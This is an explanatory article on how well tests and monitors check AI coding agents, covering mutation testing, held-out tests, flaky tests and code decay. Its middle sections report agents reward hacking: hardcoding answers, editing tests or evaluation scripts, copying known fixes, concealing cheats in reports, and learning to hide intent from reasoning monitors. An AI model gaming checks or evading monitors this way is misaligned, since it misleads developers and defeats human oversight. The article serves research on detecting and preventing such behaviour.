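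False accepts, by contrast, produce no message, so nothing prompts the agent to look again. Better tests have to reduce both false accepts and false rejects, which is why Yu and colleagues do more than add tests. Their system also generates alternative patches and loosens any test that rejects a patch judged correct. A language model makes that judgement by majority vote over three attempts, so some errors will remain.

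### Mutation testing on the order service

Mutation testing shows what a test suite misses by planting faults in the code. Suppose the suite for `order_total` has two passing tests, which check that a basket of 80 costs 80 and a basket of 120 costs 108. A tool makes a copy of the code, called a mutant, and changes `total >= 100` to `total > 100`, so that a total of exactly 100 no longer gets the discount. It then runs the suite on the mutant. Both tests still pass because neither basket totals exactly 100, so the fault goes unnoticed.

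A developer or an agent looks at the surviving mutant and asks which basket would reveal the difference. The answer is a basket of exactly 100, which should cost 90 but costs 100 in the mutant. Once this test is in the suite, the tool tries again, along with other small faults:

| Planted fault | Basket of 80 | Basket of 120 | Basket of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct prices) | 80 | 108 | 90 |
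| `>=` becomes `>` | 80 | 108 | **100** |
| `>=` becomes `<` | **72** | **120** | **100** |
| `0.90` becomes `0.95` | 80 | **114** | **95** |
| `100` becomes `99` | 80 | 108 | 90 |

The prices in bold make a test fail. The original two tests catch two of the four faults, for a mutation score of 50%. The new test raises the score to 75%. Catching the last fault requires a test with a basket between 99 and 100, such as 99.50.

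Test coverage would not have revealed these gaps. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) defines line and branch coverage as the shares of lines and branches that the tests run. The tests with baskets of 80 and 120 already run every line and both outcomes of the `if`, so coverage is 100% even without a test of the boundary.

The method requires a separate test run for each mutant. Some mutants do not change behaviour, such as one that multiplies quantity by price instead of price by quantity, so no test can catch them. A high score means only that the tests closely match the current code's behaviour. If the shop had wanted the discount to start above 100, the new test would have required the wrong behaviour, so someone has to compare the test with the original request.

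### Using planted faults to write new tests

Language models have made it easier to generate realistic faults and write tests for them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a kind of problem the company worries about, in this case leaks of private data. A model plants faults of that kind in existing code. If no existing test catches a fault, the model writes a test that does, and the system keeps it only if it passes consistently on the original code.

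Over about two months in 2024, the system processed 10,795 classes from Meta's apps and produced 571 tests. Nearly half of them (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that looked only at coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, though they rated only 36% as relevant to privacy. Acceptance varied between teams, from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger. These figures show that engineers found the tests worth having, but not how many real bugs the tests later caught.

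*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, gives some evidence on real bugs. It describes a system that generates tests for a specific code change before the change merges. A model infers what the change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong. It then plants those faults in the old version and writes tests that catch them. The system runs these tests on the proposed change. If a test passes on the old version but fails on the new one, the change has altered the code's behavior, which may or may not be intended.

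For the member discount, the model might list the risk that everyone gets the extra 5%. A test for that risk would check that a non-member with a basket of 80 still pays 80, and would fail only if the agent had put the discount in the wrong function.

This approach produced at least one such failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for Meta's older fault-based method, which did not use information about the change. The whole study covered 22,126 tests. After filtering out likely false alarms with rules and language models, the team contacted engineers about 41 cases. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers said it took only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

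One real bug in five alerts is a good rate when an engineer only has to answer a short question about each alert. The same test would work poorly as an automatic block, because about four in five of its rejections might be wrong. Meta ran the system only on changes that another model had marked as high-risk, and the study doesn't estimate how many bugs the system missed.

*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, strengthened its hidden tests using surviving mutants, which are faulty solutions that the tests had failed to catch. It reports that the original tests caught 61% of 1,688 faulty solutions and that the expanded suite caught 96%. The added tests targeted the same faulty solutions used to calculate the 96%, so the suite would probably catch a smaller share of new ones.

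### Whether tests written by agents catch faults

Agents often write the tests for their own changes, and the quality of these tests depends heavily on the task. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had patched. The tests the agents had added caught 68.1% of these faults, the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%.

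The experiment also measured how often agents' tests and hidden tests miss the same faults. If the two suites had missed faults independently, the agents' tests would have caught about 68% of the faults that the hidden tests missed. They actually caught 22.7%. Adding agents' tests is still worthwhile, but the combined suite is much weaker than one would expect from the separate scores. Some faults may be hard for any test to reach.

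*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared unit tests written by agents with tests written by human developers. On average, Claude's tests caught 75% of planted faults, Cursor's 65%, Codex's 55% and the human developers' 57%. The agents' average was 8.3 percentage points above the human average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 13.7). Claude wrote almost nine times as many tests as Codex and took about 14 times as long, so effort probably explains part of the difference between agents.

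Agents do worse when they have to test a whole program from a written description. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a complete test suite for each of 165 applications, working from detailed specifications. Each application had an average of 74 faulty versions, each breaking a single requirement. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, although 96% and 94% of their tests, respectively, passed on the correct program. When the same models wrote the applications instead, their programs passed over 90% of the reference tests.

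The generated suites were often too small and left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the faulty version ignored every path after the first. A suite that tried only one path missed the fault. More reasoning time raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 31% to 46%, at about five times the cost. The faults were deliberately narrow, and the reference suites catch all of them by construction, so the 55% figure is not a comparison with human testers. But it does show that a large suite of valid tests can still miss half of the requirements it is supposed to check.

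Agents also often leave tests out of their pull requests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents and found test changes in only 49.6% of them. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects. In nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so a passing suite gave no information about those lines.

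A test that an agent adds may not check anything relevant. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that for most merged fixes that included tests, the tests also pass on the unfixed code. A simple remedy, which FrontierCode automates, is to run new tests on the old code and require them to fail.

Checking that a new test fails on the old code works best for bug fixes. Any test that calls a new function such as `member_total` will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test never checks the price. Planting a fault in the new function is a better check for such tests. For a clean-up that isn't meant to change behaviour, the tests should pass on both versions.

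### Random inputs and trusted implementations

Ordinary tests check examples that somebody thought of. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates random inputs to look for an exception. In the order service, members should always pay 95% of the normal price:

```python
@given(baskets())
def test_member_discount(items):
    assert member_total(items) == approx(order_total(items) * 0.95)
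```

Here `baskets()` produces random baskets and `approx` ignores rounding errors. When the second agent raises the threshold to 150 in `order_total` but overlooks the copy in `member_total`, every basket from 100 up to 150 breaks the rule. If the random totals are spread evenly between 0 and 200, a quarter of them fall in that range, so a run of 100 baskets will almost certainly include one. The agent would have seen the failure before opening its pull request.

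Random inputs often miss a specific value. If prices are in whole cents, a run of 100 baskets has only about a 0.5% chance of including a total of exactly 100.00, so mutation testing remains the better way to find the boundary case. The rule being tested can also be wrong. For example, the rule that adding an item never makes a basket cheaper is false at this shop, where a basket of 99 costs 99 and adding an item for 1 brings the price down to 90. An agent told to satisfy that rule would have to break the discount.

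If a trusted version of a program exists, a test can compare the new version's output with the trusted version's, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent must write a much faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The hidden tests run both programs on many kinds of network and compare the results. A team that rewrites its pricing code could similarly run the old and new code on last year's orders and compare the prices.

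Even with a trusted version to compare against, tests still need good inputs. Egashira and colleagues let agents run the correct program while writing their tests, and the suites caught no more faults than before. The comparison also works only where behaviour should stay the same. When a change is supposed to alter some prices, someone has to separate the intended differences from the mistakes, as Meta's engineers did when they answered the alerts.

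### Held-out tests

Held-out tests must be protected from changes by the agent as well as hidden from it. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot software, applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the old code and takes the test files from the original fix, so the agent can't affect the result by changing its own copy of the tests. It then checks that the relevant tests now pass and that a fixed set of regression tests still passes.

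The test from a merged fix needs checking before it can be used as a held-out test. *RoboDx* required it to fail before the fix and pass afterwards. Of 257 candidate tasks, 122 met this condition, though some of the others may have missed it for unrelated reasons such as build problems. Further review reduced the set to 97, mostly by removing tasks where the hidden test was unfair or the change did not repair any behaviour.

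OpenAI's audits suggest that the main danger of held-out tests is false rejects, where correct code fails because the agent couldn't read the test to find a requirement the task left out. *LoLBench* avoids some false rejects by discarding added tests that depend on internal names, or on new names missing from the task description. For the order service, a held-out test could place an order through the checkout and check the final price, without assuming that a function called `member_total` exists.

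FrontierCode has a language model adjust the tests to the agent's choice of names and wording before running them. This lets more valid solutions pass, but the model could also hide a real failure. Teams using this method should check some of the adjusted tests by hand.

Hiding the tests is not enough if the solution is easy to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that this version gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions models that copied answers to SWE-Bench Pro from a project's history. This is less of a risk for a company writing held-out tests for new features, because no solution exists yet.

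### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes or fails at random on the same code, for example because it depends on the time of day or on which of two processes finishes first. If ten tests in a large suite each fail independently 2% of the time, the suite will reject about 18% of good changes. An agent that receives the error message will look for a fault that does not exist, and may add needless code to deal with it.

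The usual response to an intermittent test failure is to rerun the test and accept the change if it passes. With up to three runs, a test that fails 2% of the time on correct code almost never blocks a good change. But rerunning also lets more bad changes through. If a change introduces a fault that shows up in half of all runs, a single run would accept it 50% of the time, while the three-run rule would accept it 87.5% of the time. These intermittent faults are often the hardest to find later.

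It is safer to run the failing test 20 times on both the old and the new code. A test that fails 2% of the time will usually fail once or not at all on either version. If it fails about ten times on the new version and never on the old, the change almost certainly caused the failures. Twenty runs of one test usually take little time compared with another attempt by the agent.

Several of the benchmarks remove flaky tests in advance. Egashira and colleagues run each generated suite three times on the correct program and drop any test whose result changes. This removes the flakiest tests, but a test that fails 2% of the time has about a 94% chance of giving the same result in all three runs. Rare flakiness shows up only over many runs, so a team whose agents run the suite hundreds of times a day can find it by recording every result on unchanged code. Dropping a flaky test also leaves a gap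 in what the suite checks, so someone has to write a stable replacement.

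## When agents satisfy the check without doing the task

Weak tests sometimes pass wrong code by accident, but in reward hacking the agent gets the pass by exploiting the check. It may fit its code to the tests it can see, for instance by hardcoding the expected answer for a tested input. It may also alter the tests or the scripts that run them, or submit an existing solution it looked up, such as the fix the project's developers wrote.

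The outdated test in the order service still expects a member with a basket of 120 to pay 102.60. An agent can make every test pass by adding a special case for baskets of exactly 120, but members with that total then pay the wrong price. The agent could instead edit the test to expect 114, as a good engineer would, but the same kind of edit could also hide a bug, and only the original request shows whether the edit is correct.

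Honest mistakes can produce the same test results as hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, warn against treating every solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones as a hack. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark for reward hacking, 14 solutions fit this pattern. On review, seven were hacks, four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case, and three were heuristics, which handle many inputs by some structured method but don't solve the general problem. The distinction matters because adding visible tests helps an honest agent but gives a dishonest one more answers to copy.

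Looking up a solution is different because the code usually works. Inside a company, reusing a published fix is often sensible. Looking up solutions does harm in evals and training, where the score should reflect what the model can work out for itself.

### Shortcuts in the Qwen team's training runs

The Qwen team's training experiment, described earlier, also measured how common each kind of shortcut was. In *The Verification Horizon*, an automated reviewer went through the steps of a Qwen model's runs on coding tasks and recorded the suspicious behaviours in each:

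| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of these runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

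Some of these behaviours have innocent uses, such as searching a project's history to find out why a line exists, so the shares don't measure how often agents cheated. Only the two kinds of lookup were associated with an above-average pass rate. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task did not need it, which may be why the other behaviours helped so little. The figures don't prove that tampering is useless, since an agent that is already failing has more reason to try it.

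The team took two countermeasures. It used its task-quality judge to drop tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and training on the rest gave better results on two SWE-bench variants and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. It also penalised known shortcuts with the monitor mentioned earlier, which reads the record of the agent's commands, network access and file edits. The full averages across three SWE-bench variants were:

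| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The team credits both measures for this improvement, but the comparison varies only the monitor, so it does not show how much the task-quality judge contributed.

The monitored model passed fewer tasks overall, so a team that compared the two models only on test results would have chosen the unmonitored one. But about 42% of the unmonitored model's passes involved a detected shortcut. Some of those passes may still have produced correct code, particularly where the agent copied the original fix.

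### What agents do when the tests are wrong

Faulty tests make hacking much more common. EvilGenie consists of 154 difficult programming problems, and the agent can read and edit the test files. In nine of the problems, which Gabor and colleagues call ambiguous, the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. They ran three commercial agents with 2025 models:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
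|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hacked, 9 ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the difference between clear and ambiguous problems is large for all three. If 5% of a team's tasks had faulty tests and these pooled rates applied, those tasks would account for about 60% of the hacks. In that case, repairing tests that reject good changes would also remove much of the hacking.

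For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests from two benchmarks so that no solution could both follow the written task and pass, for example by altering one expected value. They told the agents to follow the task description and to stop if a test contradicted it, so any pass counted as cheating. With one altered value per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests against instructions, and others wrote code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

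A pass on an impossible task is not always as bad as it sounds. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of these cases the agent corrects a wrong test, which is arguably desirable even when the instructions forbid it. In a real project, the test may instead be right and the description out of date. In either case, the team needs the agent to mention the conflict.

Agents also take shortcuts when they have an honest alternative. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. Judges found hacking in 20.8% of runs by Kimi K2.5 and 76.1% by Claude Opus 4.6, with five of the seven agents above 50%. These rates are far higher than EvilGenie's on clear problems. One possible reason is that using leaked data looks much more like ordinary work than writing an expected answer into the code does.

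### Rates for current models

The most recent figures vary widely even within one model family. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the short problems from ImpossibleBench. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8%, and Haiku 5.5, the smallest, on 1.7%. The models always cheated by adding a special case to the code. A special case cannot satisfy the contradictory tests in half of the tasks, so all of Sonnet's cheating was in the other half, which had a single altered value. Its rate there was 43%.

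*Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a type of report that developers publish with new models. According to this summary, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when a prompt told it not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These problems differ from Ghosh's, so the two sets of figures do not form a trend.

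Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also covers real use. Internal monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure covers all kinds of work, most of which probably gives the model no reason to cheat, unlike the impossible problems, which always do. The model was also less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

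OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and it considered none of these values reliable.

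Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agents, measured how much access to known fixes raises benchmark scores. Under stricter conditions, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.16% to 82.03%. The drop was generally larger for newer models, though not for GPT models. On SWE-bench Pro, it was largest for Cursor's model, Composer 2.5. Cursor no longer treats that model's standard score as reliable.

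### Defences that change the incentive

An agent has less reason to cheat if the request explains what to do when the tests are wrong and allows it to stop. In *ImpossibleBench*, the loosest prompt told agents to implement the function and pass all tests. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code around the tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the opposite approach, telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. On a problem with a faulty test, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

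*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) compared several defences on EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems. Eight models got a tool for reporting a faulty test, a written policy against hardcoding answers and editing tests, both, or neither. A further group got only a brief instruction in the prompt. The results, with some from the other experiments, were:

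| Defence | Source | Cheating without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of loosest, GPT-5, short problems | Zhong and colleagues | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and call a human, GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | Zhong and colleagues | 54% | 9% |
| One sentence against special-casing tests, Sonnet 5.5 | Ghosh | 37% | 2% |
| Brief instruction, eight models | Gomez | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool, eight models | Gomez | 23.6% | 15.0% |
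| Written policy, eight models | Gomez | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool, eight models | Gomez | 23.6% | 5.3% |

The combination in the last row had no detectable effect on the share of problems solved (50.6% before, 52.5% after), and six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The reports also helped find broken tests, as 99.4% of the reports identified a real fault. Gomez included only models that cheated at least 8% of the time in a first screening and chose problems with known faults, so 23.6% is not a typical rate.

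Instructions reduce cheating more in some settings than in others. On the SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, and the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts about valid methods did not reliably reduce hacking. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found in small samples that some agents quoted a rule and then broke it by adding substitutes for missing software components.

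In Ghosh's experiments, 16 of 55 cheats were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any tests. Limiting retries would not have prevented those, although retries do add to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions, the cheating rate on contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only prevented agents from editing them without hurting honest work, but agents could still write special cases for the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. In Gomez's experiment, 15 of the 19 hacks that remained under the combined defence involved changes to the test files. Write protection might have stopped most of these, unless the agents had turned to hardcoding.

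Later agents can also learn to cheat from a cheat that passes the check. Vaid gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In a test where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. The results suggest that a team should delete rejected cheats from anything later agents read, rather than just label them.

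### Defences that only detect

Held-out tests, test-file comparisons and LLM judges catch different hacks. On EvilGenie's clear problems, no hardcoded solution passed the held-out tests, but three of Claude's heuristic solutions did. Test-file comparisons found several cases where Gemini had deleted a test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. As a judge, GPT-5 found all the known hacks on the clear problems and raised one false alarm. But the sample contained only 12 confirmed cases, and Gabor and colleagues did not review all the unflagged solutions.

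Judges do worse on larger changes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models from 2025 caught 86–89% of cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent kept an outdated setting because the altered test expected it, and the judge accepted the agent's explanation that this preserved compatibility with older code. Ghosh's judge, Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest solutions, while fixed rules caught 27 of the cheats. But Ghosh's tasks were single functions, so we can't infer from this result how well a current judge would do on a large change.

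The same judge caught all 55 cheats when it read only the agent's final report. When asked what it had changed and what the user should know, the agent named its special case every time. Without that question, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Asking takes very little effort, but an agent that wanted to hide a cheat could leave it out of its answer.

Recording each step reveals some behavior that the finished code does not. In three of Ghosh's runs, the agent disabled a test and later restored it, so comparing the final files would have missed the change. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants traps in realistic tasks and automatically records when an agent exploits one, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions, though each trap detects only the exploit it was built for.

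Telling an agent that its session is monitored can also reduce cheating. On 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times with no notice, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the session, and 6 times when told only that the session was recorded. Its success on the original tasks stayed about the same. The plain rule against special-casing reduced cheating further, to one case, so fear of being caught may not be the main reason the notices worked.

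### Whether a monitor keeps its value in training

A monitor that only blocks merges doesn't change the model. If its verdict also lowers the reward in training, the model learns to avoid the penalty, which it can do by giving up the shortcut or by taking it in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which Ghosh and Vaid both describe, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of hack, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a model under strong optimization kept hacking but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Anthropic found that a current model, Mythos 5.1, was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

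The Qwen team's monitor reads commands and file edits, which are probably harder to disguise than reasoning. But the same monitor set the penalty and measured the hacking. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor missed, passes that used it would count as clean. The team's regular updates to the monitor make this less likely, but a check by people, or by a monitor not used in training, would be better evidence that hacking fell to 0.56%.

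*Countdown-Code* has such an independent measure. Small models must combine given numbers to reach a target, and they can edit both the puzzle and its test. The correct answer is easy to verify, so Khalifa and colleagues could count every false pass. They trained eight models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the test, and only two learned to cheat.

They next trained the other models on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on more than 96% of puzzles, although Llama 3.1 8B still did not. Qwen2.5-7B also cheated more on ordinary coding problems, where a separate judge found hacks in 38% of its passing solutions, compared with 3% before any of this training.

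Removing the cheats from the examples worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty during reinforcement learning reduced hacking to below 20% while the honest success rate kept rising. On ordinary coding problems, the largest penalty cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15%. Prompts that forbade tampering also reduced hacking, but the honest success rate fell to about 40% with the milder prompt and to zero with the stricter one.

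So training against a detector can reduce hacking itself. But every cheat in this puzzle requires changing a file in a way a simple comparison reveals, so the model could not hide one. The experiment therefore does not contradict Baker and colleagues, whose monitor had to infer intention from text the model could change.

A team that uses a ready-made model faces a milder version of the problem. If the agent sees what the monitor flags, it can revise its change until nothing is flagged. To detect this, the team can run a second monitor on a sample of accepted changes and never show the agent the results. If the first monitor flags fewer and fewer hacks while the second flags as many as before, the agent is probably avoiding the first monitor, and that monitor's count no longer measures how much hacking there is.

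## Experiments in which agents build on their own earlier changes

Most of the experiments described so far give an agent one task and then reset the code, so the agent never has to work with the results of its own design choices. *SWE-EVO* (2025) was an early attempt to test agents on longer tasks. It argued for these on the grounds that agents were already scoring up to 75% on SWE-bench Verified, and that up to 80% of software engineering effort goes into maintaining and extending existing programs. According to *SWE-Milestone*, each SWE-EVO task combines all the changes between two releases of a real project. This makes the task bigger, but the next task still starts from a fresh copy of human-written code. In 2026, several groups instead had agents make a series of changes, each starting from the code the agent had already written.

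### Extending the same program several times

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program for the first specification. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and extends its existing program. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching code. The first version only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later versions must also handle JavaScript and C++, match code by its structure, repair what they find, and finally support three more languages. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version must rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

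The specifications describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose the internal design. It never sees the tests that grade it or their results, although the specifications include some examples. Each checkpoint starts a new session, so the agent knows its earlier work only from the code. Nobody reviews what it writes. The standard prompt is to write a program that fully solves the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do." The experiment therefore measures how code decays when an agent has no external tests, no memory and no reason to tidy up. Most teams provide at least one of those three things, so the results don't show how much code would decay in an ordinary project.

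GPT 5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing 14.8% of the checkpoints. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. To pass a checkpoint, a program must pass all the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one unrepaired mistake can make it fail every later checkpoint. If only the new tests had counted, GPT 5.5 would have passed 28.1%. This means that in nearly half of the cases where its program passed all the new tests, it failed at least one earlier test. GPT 5.5 passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification explicitly describes, at 66.8% of checkpoints, so many of its failures involved error handling and less obvious cases.

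### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of structural decay. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions the function contains. Each function then gets a mass:

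mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion = (mass of all functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose the order service consists of three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `format_receipt` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| `shipping_cost` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `checkout` | 12 | 49 | 12 × 7 = 84 |

The total mass is 126, and only `checkout` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 84/126, or 0.67. If an agent split `checkout` into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would drop to zero, even if nobody could change one half without changing the other. Such jumps matter less in a program with many functions, but splitting a function like this always lowers erosion.

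The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

A tool uses 137 rules to find wasteful lines, including a rule for variables that the code uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If 15 of the 90 lines above are wasteful, 18 are duplicated, and 6 are both, verbosity is (15 + 18 − 6)/90, or 0.30.

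### How the programs decayed

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some growth is natural as a program gains features, but erosion and verbosity are shares, so they would not rise if the new code were as clean as the old.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function at the first checkpoint of an eight-part problem. By the last checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. It handled seven command-line options, each with its own nearly identical pair of branches, and the agent never wrote a shared helper for them. This is the same problem as the copied discount rule in the order service, on a larger scale. Copying also explains most of the growth in verbosity, since duplication rose by 96% over the runs, while the density of the other wasteful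 patterns rose by only 0.3%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, with up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The averages differ by a factor of 2.0 for erosion and 2.3 for verbosity. Project size doesn't seem to explain the gap in erosion, because hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub had about the same erosion (0.33) as major ones (0.37). The verbosity gap is less certain, because some of the 137 rules came from patterns seen in agents' code and are likely to find more waste there. The verbosity measure also counts deliberate duplication. For example, the machine-learning library Transformers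 scores 0.45 because its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models.

The comparison of speeds is weaker still. Each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, where one long function can change the averages a lot. Each step in the human histories is a commit to an established project, and many of those projects are much larger. No people solved the same 36 problems under the same conditions, which would have been a fairer test.

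### Quality instructions in the prompt

Two further prompts asked for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then clean it up. The first had the larger effect on quality:

| Model | Erosion, standard → anti-slop | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
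|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to a third. That is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion, which fell by 34% to 57% in this table. The table's figures are averages over all checkpoints. For the starting point alone, the paper reports reductions of up to 62.3% in erosion and 34.8% in verbosity.

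The prompts did not slow the decline. Quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it started with. The prompt did give GPT 5.5 a better start, with erosion 0.28 lower. At the average rise of 0.026 per checkpoint, it would take about 11 checkpoints to lose that advantage. The longest problems have only eight, so the code was still cleaner at the end. Over hundreds of changes, the same advantage would probably not matter much.

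The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and the share of checkpoints passed fell by 2.4 percentage points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first. GPT 5.5's drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is a difference of 11 checkpoints out of 196, and a few early mistakes could explain it if they made every later checkpoint fail.

The agents received instructions on what to aim for, but not the erosion or verbosity scores that would have shown whether they succeeded. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether returning these scores after every change would help. The *Metrics-in-the-Loop* experiment, in which agents did see complexity scores, suggests that it could.

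### Whether complexity predicts the cost of later changes

Erosion matters to a team only if it makes later work slower or less reliable. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by correlating measures of the code at one checkpoint with the agent's cost and pass rate at the next:

| Measure | Correlation with next cost | Correlation with next pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Share of duplicated code | 0.11 | −0.04 |
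| Complexity of the most complex function | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Total lines of code | 0.50 | −0.21 |

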